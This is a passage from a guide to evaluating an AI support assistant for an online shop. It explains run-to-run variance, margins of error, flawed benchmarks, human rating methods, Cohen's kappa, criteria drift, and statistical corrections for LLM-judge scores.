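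These formulas work for a single case but can be badly wrong when applied to a suite's average score, because some cases are much easier than others. Suppose the assistant always succeeds on three quarters of the cases and always fails on the rest. Its average is 75%, and so are pass@k and pass^k for any k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% in at least one.

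A team therefore has to estimate both measures for each case and then average each measure across cases. If a case succeeds in c of n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate its pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20 ÷ 56, or 36%.

### How far a score can be off

The shop's suite now has 200 cases, and the assistant passes 180 of them, or 90%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set that the team might have written. The standard error of the pass rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

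standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 2.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, to each side, so it runs from 86% to 94%. It reflects uncertainty about similar cases and doesn't estimate how often the assistant succeeds with customers, since the shop chose many of its cases because they had gone wrong.

Suppose a new version passes 174 cases, or 87%. If the shop treats the two scores as separate samples, their errors combine, and the estimated change is a drop of 3 points, plus or minus 6, so the shop can't tell whether the new version is worse. It would need nearly 1,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

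It can do much better by comparing the two versions case by case. Both versions find many of the same cases easy or hard, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. Only the cases where the verdict changed matter:

- If the new version fails six cases that the old one passed and fixes none, the drop is 3 points, plus or minus 2.4. This is unlikely to be chance.
- If it fails ten that used to pass and fixes four, the drop is again 3 points, but plus or minus 3.6. This could be chance.

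Even in the less favourable example, the shop would need only about 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Running each case several times also helps. A case's verdict can change because the new version is worse at it, or because the assistant happened to succeed in one run and fail in the next. Averaging the runs reduces the second kind of variation. Suppose this run-to-run variation accounts for three quarters of the variance in the example with ten losses and four gains. With ten runs of each case per version, the margin would shrink from 3.6 points to 2.1, and the shop could detect the drop with its existing 200 cases.

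This proportion is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. For a typical pair on a set of 164 programming questions, a difference had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing alone reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for judgements of tone.

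A team that counts ten runs of 200 cases as 2,000 cases will calculate a margin of error that is too small. The same happens if it counts related cases, such as ten rewordings of one refund request, as independent. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Many published results have no margin of error, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

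Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce variation in scores between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores at temperature zero varied about as much as the others. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a test at zero would have understated its performance at the setting people use.

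For regression tests, the list of failed cases is often more useful than the total. If all six newly failed cases involve payment time-outs, the shop should rerun them and read the traces, even if the change in the total is within the margin of error.

### When the test is wrong

A low score can also result from problems with the test. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first and 95% later. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's maintainers, explains the increase. Replacing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step, raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting nine tasks raised it to 95%.

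Some of the grading errors came from how the maintainers set the tolerance for answers. They had run each task three times by hand and based the tolerance on the spread of the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the tolerance was zero, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The maintainers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that needed a dataset no longer available online. They hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built, so there were few good answers for the grader to reject.

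The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original scaffold than with the new one. A score therefore describes a model together with its software, and a shop choosing a model should test each candidate inside its own assistant.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. OpenAI reviewed only problems that were difficult for its model, so the share for the full set is probably lower, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full set. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating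 signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

A faulty test can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated target therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

Teams usually investigate failures but not passes, so they are more likely to find errors that lowered a score than errors that raised it. The do-nothing agent is an easy way to check for errors that raised it. The shop could run one assistant that never replies and another that refunds everyone, then examine any case that either of them passes.

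### A prompt improvement that made some tasks worse

Even a small suite can show that a sensible-looking change does harm. In Commey's experiment, general-purpose rules lowered one model's score on questions requiring cited answers. The experiment was part of a larger ablation, a study that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each one does. The ablation tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three suites of 30 cases. One suite required data in a strict format called JSON, one required answers with citations, and one required replies that followed exact instructions, such as a given number of bullet points. Simple code graded every case, which passed only if it met every check.

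Commey ran each case once under each of five conditions: a basic prompt, the same prompt with a short reminder to follow instructions, the basic prompt with generic rules added, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written not to conflict with the task. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30.

| Model and task | Basic | Reminder | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
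|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, JSON | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, citations | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, JSON | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, citations | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The full improved prompt made both models far better at producing JSON, but Qwen's citation score fell from 26 to 16. The generic rules also improved Qwen's JSON output but made its citations much worse. A team that tested only JSON output would have approved either change.

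The largest differences are much too big to be chance, but many of the smaller ones could be. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 on citations, which Commey counts as a decline, is a difference of only three cases in a single run. The grading looked for citation marks and expected words but did not check whether the cited source supported the answer.

The results for JSON also depended on the test. In Commey's earlier comparison, which used 20 hand-written cases, an improved prompt lowered Llama's JSON score from 100% to 90%. In the later comparison, an improved prompt raised the score from 0 to 28 out of 30. The basic prompt often produced data surrounded by explanations or formatting marks, which the later test counted as a failure. The results most likely reversed because the later check was stricter, though the prompts may also have changed.

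### What a suite misses

An offline test suite catches known failures before customers encounter them, but it misses failures on inputs nobody thought to test, such as a refund request that mixes Polish and English.

Suites also tend to contain short conversations, because long ones are harder to write and grade, and this hides errors that build up over many steps. If the assistant handles each step correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete 95% of five-step conversations but only 61% of fifty-step ones. Short tests can also hide improvements. According to Anthropic, the code review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests, which allowed a single attempt, did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

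The test setup can also differ from the real product. A dummy payment system may always respond at once, while the real one is sometimes slow. The test may also use a simulated customer instead of a real one. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%.

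The researchers then asked people in four countries to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, spread evenly across six difficulty levels. The agent's average success rate across those levels was 50% with simulated customers and 45% with participants in the United States. These averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39% of people. Some of this difference is due to chance, since the researchers set the difficulty levels from just five runs per task. The simulated customers were also politer and asked more questions than the people did.

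The agent succeeded with 51% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group. The participants were paid and followed a script, unlike real customers, so these figures don't establish whether a suite predicts live results.

### Saturation and age

A suite is saturated when the product passes every solvable case. A saturated suite can still show that something has broken, but not whether a new version is better. Saturation can happen quickly. Anthropic notes that the leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to over 80% within a year.

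Faulty cases also matter more as scores rise. Suppose four of the shop's 200 cases have a wrong expected answer. When the assistant passes half the suite, these are four of 100 failures, and hardly anyone will notice them. Once it passes 97%, they are four of the six remaining failures, and developers who try to fix those six will mostly be training the assistant to give wrong answers.

Suites also become less useful with age. Public cases may end up in the training data of later models, which can then reproduce the answers. Private cases lose value too, because developers who adjust a prompt until it passes the same 200 cases may end up with one that works on little else. The shop can guard against this by keeping some cases out of development. It also has to keep the expected answers up to date. If it shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a case about a 20-day-old purchase will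 fail every version that applies the new policy correctly, until someone changes the expected answer.

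## Human quality ratings

Some failures that an offline suite misses are obvious to anyone who reads the conversation. "Human evaluation" can mean four different activities, each used to answer a different question.

### Four kinds of human judgement

A domain expert, such as an experienced support manager at the online shop, can read traces to find out what goes wrong and decide what should count as a failure. In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to evaluate AI products, recommend that the expert start without a detailed rubric (a list of criteria for judging a response). The expert writes free-form notes on at least 30 traces and sorts them into types of failure. An AI agent can then suggest similar cases for the expert to accept or reject. The review continues until new traces reveal no new types of failure, which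 usually takes 100 traces or more. Because the traces are deliberately chosen for variety, the results don't show how common each type of failure is.

Trained raters who apply a rubric can estimate how often a known fault occurs, or which of two versions has fewer faults. Google's rater programme is a very large example. Such raters need precise instructions because they don't know the product as well as the support manager does. Husain and Shankar would give outside raters only narrow tasks, such as checking that a phone number is valid.

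In free exploration, expert testers invent their own requests and look for failures that nobody has thought of. A tester at the shop might try to claim the same refund twice. One success proves that the failure is possible but not that it is frequent. Testers may also have only a vague sense that something is wrong, and managers can easily dismiss it, as OpenAI did before a release in 2025. Ordinary users do something similar when they try a new model on a few favourite questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studies this habit, known as "vibe-testing".

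Users reacting to their own conversations can say whether they got what they wanted, but a member of the public the shop pays to read someone else's conversation has to guess.

Experts and users also care about different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and maths teachers, and ten people who had used such services, to write criteria for a chatbot's answers. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. The users asked more often for plain language and a clear layout. If only the support manager rates replies, the shop may approve some that are correct but hard for customers to follow.

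### Pass/fail labels, scales and preferences

Husain and Shankar advise teams to label outputs pass or fail instead of scoring them from 1 to 5. Raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A pass/fail label is quicker and makes them decide what they would accept. It is also easier to act on, since a rise in an average score from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved. Husain and Shankar suggest tracking gradual progress with several yes/no checks. The shop could check separately whether a reply states the refund amount, the payment method and the expected date.

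They offer this advice as opinion based on experience, and their argument that scales need larger samples to detect a difference is doubtful. It can be true when raters use a scale erratically, but otherwise a pass/fail label discards information. Suppose the shop's pass mark is equivalent to 3 out of 5, and a new version turns many 3s into 4s. The pass rate would stay the same, but the average score would rise.

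People can also use scales consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that human panels using a 0–5 scale had reliability scores of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, on six sets of tasks, including open-ended questions and summaries. This is weaker evidence for a team that has one person rate each trace, because a panel's combined score can be reliable even if its members differ.

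A third option is to show raters two outputs and ask which is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both this way and on a 1–5 scale. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.80 when the rankings came from preferences and 0.70 when they came from ratings. The advantage of preferences tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, and it remained when both methods used the same number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing image captions was faster and more consistent than rating them directly. Neither study tested conversations, but tone is probably similar, since people can often say which of two replies is warmer without being able to score either.

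However, a preference doesn't show whether either output is good enough. If both versions of the assistant falsely promise a refund, the rater can only choose the more polite one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used preferences to put the paintings in order and ratings to set the scale. Comparisons can also take much more work, and the full study collected 45,900 preferences and 3,750 ratings.

The best rating format depends on the quality being judged. After a pilot study, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used two levels for whether a reply was reasonable, three for its style and five for its content. Participants had found five levels of style confusing. The paper also concluded that if people see reasonableness as yes or no, asking which of two replies is more reasonable only adds noise. The shop could use pass/fail labels for whether the assistant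 handled the refund correctly, and side-by-side preferences for tone.

### Cohen's kappa

When two people rate the same traces, the simplest measure of agreement is the share on which they give the same label. This can be misleading if failures are rare, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

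Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two raters at the shop each label the same 100 traces:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| A fails | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 traces. Each passes 94% of them, so by chance they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% and both fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

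The low kappa reflects a real problem, because each rater found six failures but they had only one in common. Someone who passed every trace without reading it would agree with rater A on 94% of them, more than rater B's 90%, but would have a kappa of 0. If each rater had failed half the traces, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

With so few failures, kappa is also very uncertain. If the raters had agreed on two of their six failures instead of one, kappa would have been 0.29. The shop should look at the whole table, and it can get a steadier estimate by adding traces likely to contain failures. For testing an automated grader, Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 examples each of passes and failures. The shop can't use a sample enriched this way to estimate how often the assistant fails.

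For larger groups of raters and for rating scales, researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. It is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and 0.67 is a common minimum for even tentative conclusions.

### What disagreement means

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake. A rater who passes the cracked kettle conversation without opening the trace will probably change the label after seeing the payment time-out. The shop can find out how often raters are careless by including some traces with known answers and having people rate some traces twice.

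Raters who are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another are probably applying different standards. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of paired texts on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by about a quarter of a point on average, and never by more than one point. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

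Raters sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether each error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers agreed on 69% of the 117 cases. Most of the disagreement involved four types of error that didn't fit the question well. Invented evidence, for example, may make a doctor more confident without changing the treatment. Agreement was 84% without those four types. Removing the most disputed cases always raises agreement, but in this study there is also a plausible reason for reviewers to read the question differently.

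The shop can fix an unclear standard by adding a rule. If the payment system is down and the assistant passes the customer to a person, one rater may consider the problem "resolved" and another may not. Husain and Shankar recommend that people label the same cases independently, discuss their disagreements, add a rule or example to the rubric, and relabel the affected cases. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

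Other disagreements remain even when the wording is clear. Two experienced managers may both understand the returns policy and still differ over whether the assistant should bend it for a loyal customer who is one day late. The shop has to choose a policy for such cases, and a majority vote among raters would only hide that choice. When several answers are acceptable, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) suggests letting raters mark every reasonable label, because making them pick one captures less of what they think.

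For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar prefer to give one expert the final say from the start. This makes decisions faster, but a company with only one rater can't find out whether other competent people would disagree.

### Criteria drift

Even one person's standards can change as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this **criteria drift** in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

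The researchers observed nine practitioners with experience building language-model products as they used a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They were given the task of extracting the names of well-known people or organisations from 100 tweets, but could change it. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit. Participants then marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the automated checks that best matched their marks.

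Five of the nine participants changed their criteria in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

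The study was small, and most participants worked on the same short task. Their criteria might have stopped changing with more time. Shankar and colleagues did not test this, but they doubt it because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

Later research supports the basic finding. Szymanski and colleagues had 20 participants write criteria before and after seeing three chatbot answers to each request. Both the experts and the users added criteria when they noticed errors or omissions. One dietitian, for instance, ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But participants also began to ask for things the answers already contained, such as bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. The study had no comparison group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some additions may have come from having more time to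 think. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that builds on the basic finding by helping people derive criteria from cases.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a study in which 63 researchers rated a research idea out of 10 and rated it again a median of 23 days later. The reliability of the repeated ratings was moderate, at 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, so the study is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that standards move in a particular direction. The relative importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for changes in how participants rated the repeated idea. That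 correction was imprecise because it relied on a single idea per person.

A team that writes a rubric before reading any outputs will therefore probably leave something out. Farrow and colleagues had language models score original and altered medical answers against the rubrics of three benchmarks. The most common result was the same score for both. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics were worst at catching, because it is hard to list in advance every dose that an answer might get wrong. A person using the same rubric might notice such an error but have nowhere to record it, so the shop's rating form should include a space for other problems.

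Revising a rubric doesn't always improve it. After reading 50 replies that say a refund is "on its way" without giving a date, the shop's raters may stop objecting to the missing date. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before they see any outputs, but Husain and Shankar warn that an early rubric can make reviewers overlook problems outside it. The shop could first write down the requirements that come from its refund policy, then add the rest after reading traces. Labelled outputs also help correct a rubric written by a language model. In the experiments in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), only a small set of labelled outputs moved such rubrics closer to the intended standard, and letting the model review its own rubric undid the gain.

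Comparisons still need a fixed rubric. If the shop tightens its standard between two releases, the pass rate may fall even though the assistant has improved. The shop should revise the rubric only between comparisons, and regrade a sample of old outputs under the new version.

### How much can raters disagree?

Raters can disagree on almost everything when the questions are subjective. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied short texts explaining why a streaming service recommended a film. A language model wrote the explanations from 18 kinds of prompt, which differed in how much they revealed about the viewer and the recommendation system. Fourteen language models then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how satisfying and persuasive they were.

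The researchers had 216 online participants rate 100 explanations in the same way, 20 from each of five kinds of prompt. Each participant rated eight, so each explanation received about 17 sets of ratings. Agreement was barely better than chance, with alpha ranging from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the kind of prompt. Choosing less ambiguous explanations hardly helped, since alpha among people was only 0.079 even for those that the language models had rated most consistently. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement, because the researchers had excluded the 18 people who failed an attention check.

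The participants may have had good reasons to differ. They had to imagine having watched somebody else's films, and people vary in what persuades them to watch something. Agreement should be much higher on whether the shop's assistant refunded the right amount. The averages were also more informative than the individual ratings, because they differed clearly between the kinds of prompt.

But the highest of those averages, 3.63, went to explanations that could not have been accurate. The prompt for these gave the model no information about the viewer's history or how the system worked, so the model made up plausible reasons. The lowest average, 3.12, went to explanations that used the system's actual reason for the recommendation. These were also the shortest, at about 28 words, and participants generally preferred longer and denser texts. The study therefore can't show whether participants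 liked the invented reasons themselves or the extra detail, but participants did not mark explanations down for being invented.

### What raters catch and miss

People can notice when an apology sounds insincere, when a reply answers a slightly different question from the one the customer asked, or when there is a problem that no rubric mentions. Husain and Shankar describe a support agent that passes refund requests to a person exactly as the policy requires. A team might have to read several of these conversations before realising that the process frustrates customers.

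Reading takes time, which limits how many such problems people can find. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, or 100 of the shop's customers every week. If raters read 300 conversations at random, they have only a 26% chance of seeing even one example. The shop can improve the odds by selecting traces with time-outs, repeated attempts or unusual length. It should also keep some random traces in every batch, because a targeted search mostly finds the kinds of problem the team already suspects.

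Raters also get tired, and they don't check everything equally well. In Shankar and colleagues' study, some people graded continuously for up to ten minutes, while others stopped after ten outputs. Three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind. Several didn't trust their own judgement on things like word count, which code can check exactly. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. They also treated long answers and large numbers of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. These habits can also affect automated scores, because teams use human ratings to correct them.

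Raters can't check a claim without evidence, however good their instructions are. Someone who reads only the messages about the cracked kettle will probably pass the conversation, so the shop should show the payment record next to the reply. Husain and Shankar similarly suggest linking each fact in an AI-written medical report to its source so that a doctor can check it. If there is no evidence to show, for example when the assistant says that a certain kettle often leaks, raters need a "cannot tell" option. Otherwise they may pass the claim just because it sounds confident.

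## Checking automated graders against human ratings

The shop can't pay people to rate 100,000 conversations a week or to regrade its test suite for every new version, so an LLM judge does most of the grading that code can't do. Using the same judge for the offline suite and the live traces makes the two sets of scores comparable, but a fault in the judge distorts both. If the judge is too lenient about vague answers, the offline and live scores will agree, but both will be too high. Human ratings of the same traces can reveal this.

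An unchecked automated grader can agree very poorly with people. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, gave two small language models the original annotation instructions for five tasks, including planning trips and describing products. They compared the models' scores with human feedback using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. Graders that the researchers built from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback usually did better, but the best reached only 0.38. Stronger models would probably do better on these subjective tasks, but a team can't know how much better without human ratings.

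### Validating a judge step by step

The most common mistake, according to *AI Evals*, is to ask one judge to catch many kinds of error. Suppose the shop builds a judge for a single failure, a reply that misstates the returns policy. It can validate the judge in four steps:

1. A domain expert labels 100 to 200 traces as pass or fail, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The team splits the labelled traces into three parts. It can use 10% to 20% as examples in the judge's prompt, and it divides the rest equally between a development set and a test set.
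3. The team runs the judge on the development set, reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert, and revises the prompt.
4. When the prompt is final, the team runs the judge once on the test set.

The expert shouldn't see the judge's verdicts because they can influence the labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its labelling form, which showed the verdict.

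When the judge and the expert disagree on an example in the development set, the prompt may be badly worded, the judge may lack information such as the date of the order, or the expert's label may be wrong. Husain and Shankar advise reading some disagreements before using software that tunes the prompt automatically, since rewording can't supply a missing date. Too much information can also make a judge less accurate, so they suggest removing parts of the trace one at a time to see whether agreement with the expert changes.

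The test set has to stay separate because each revision fits the prompt more closely to the development cases. If the team revises the prompt again after seeing the test results, it needs new test cases.

Suppose the shop labels 200 traces, half of them failures, and puts 80 in the test set. The judge gives these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 36 | 4 | 40 |
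| Good traces | 2 | 38 | 40 |

The judge's detection rate, also called its true positive rate or sensitivity, is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Its false-alarm rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%, so it correctly passes 95% of good traces.

If 3.5% of live conversations contain this failure, the expert would have to read nearly 2,900 random traces to find 100 failures, so the shop has to search for likely failures. Including more failures doesn't by itself distort the two rates, because the shop calculates each one separately. But if the search finds mainly obvious failures, the detection rate will look better than it is.

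### Why raw agreement misleads

In live traffic, 35 of every 1,000 conversations would contain the failure. The judge would flag about 32 of them, along with 48 of the 965 good conversations, and agree with the expert on about 95% of all conversations. As with agreement between two human raters, that figure means little when failures are rare, because a judge that passed every conversation would agree with the expert 96.5% of the time.

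Over a week, the judge would flag roughly 8,000 conversations, but only about 40% of those flags would be correct, and the other 4,800 conversations would be fine. The flags are still a good way to find failures, since a flagged conversation is about 11 times as likely as an average one to contain the failure, but the number of flags is not the number of failures.

A judge can also estimate a rate almost correctly while getting many individual cases wrong. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which mostly cancelled out and shifted the estimated rate by only 4 points. Such a judge may be good enough for tracking a rate but not for deciding which customers should get an apology.

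### Correcting the failure rate

The shop can use the two error rates to estimate how many conversations really fail. The judge's flags consist of the failures it detects and the good conversations it flags by mistake:

share flagged = detection rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

Rearranging this gives:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

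If the judge flags 8% of live traffic, the estimated failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, less than half the uncorrected figure. With these error rates, the share of conversations the judge flags is higher than the true failure rate when fewer than a third of conversations fail, and lower when more do.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and included the uncertainty in both error rates:

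variance ≈ [p(1 − p) ÷ N + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f) ÷ G + r² × d(1 − d) ÷ F] ÷ (d − f)²

Here p is the share of N live traces that the grader flags, and r is the corrected failure rate. The false-alarm rate f comes from G traces labelled good, and the detection rate d comes from F traces labelled as failures.

With 40 good traces and 40 failures, the shop's estimate is 3.5%, plus or minus 7.7 points. The real rate could be anything from zero to 11%, even though the judge scored 100,000 conversations. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If it were really 2%, the estimate would be 6.8%, and at 8% the estimate would be zero. Labelling more failures would hardly help, but labelling 1,000 good traces instead of 40 would reduce the margin to 1.6 points.

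A weak judge makes the margin much wider because the formula divides by the difference between the rates at which the judge flags failures and good traces. If a judge flags 60% of failures and 40% of good traces, that difference is 0.2, so the correction makes any error in the overall share flagged five times larger.

Published results show that scores corrected with a small labelled set can be unreliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled cases for each of two versions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labels of one class, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero, which is impossible.

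A team can also find the interval by simulation, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did. Its judge correctly identified 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the software randomly redrew the papers under study and both of the judge's error rates, then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

If the shop can collect 1,000 labels, it may not need the judge for this estimate. Human ratings of 1,000 random conversations would give a margin of 1.1 points, better than the 1.6 points above. Lee and colleagues found that the corrected judge has the advantage over human ratings alone when it is very accurate and the rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human ratings alone, but a small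 model was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction is more attractive if the shop can measure the judge's two error rates once and reuse them every week. It remains valid when the share of failures changes, but only if those error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require the two error rates. The team averages the judge's scores over all traces, then adds the average gap between the human and judge scores on a random labelled sample:

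estimate = (1 ÷ N) Σ Jᵢ + (1 ÷ n) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

J is the judge's score and H is the human score, each 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The first sum covers all N traces and the second covers the n labelled ones. Suppose the judge flags 8.0% of the week's conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 8.6% and people find failures in 4.0%. The average of H − J is −4.6 points, so the estimate is 8.0 − 4.6 = 3.4%. This is lower than the 4.0% that people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole week, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures.

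The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled sample is random. Its variance is:

variance = var(J) ÷ N + var(H − J) ÷ n

An estimate from human ratings alone has a variance of var(H) ÷ n. When N is very large, the method therefore saves labels only if the gap between human and judge ratings varies less than the human ratings do. The shop's judge doesn't meet this condition because its many false alarms raise the variance of the gap to 0.050, compared with 0.034 for the human ratings.

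*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on all traces − judge's average on the labelled traces)

This estimate is the human average alone when w is 0 and essentially the original method's estimate when w is 1. The best weight for the shop's judge is about 0.39, which would make the estimate 3.8%. The table compares the methods for a true failure rate of 3.5%, with 1,000 random human ratings and 100,000 judge scores.

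| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±1.1 |
| Correction with the two error rates | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.9 |

With the best weight, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and judge scores. The correlation here is 0.58, so the shop saves about a third of its labels. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase the saving to about two thirds, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 40%. When failures are rare, a team that wants an accurate estimate of the failure rate should work on false alarms first.

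Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, even the unweighted method has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the data as the labelled sample. The correction's 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which made them almost useless. The weighted method's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 40 to 50 human labels in each sample would have given an interval of about 0.25 alone, so judges this weak saved little or no human labelling.

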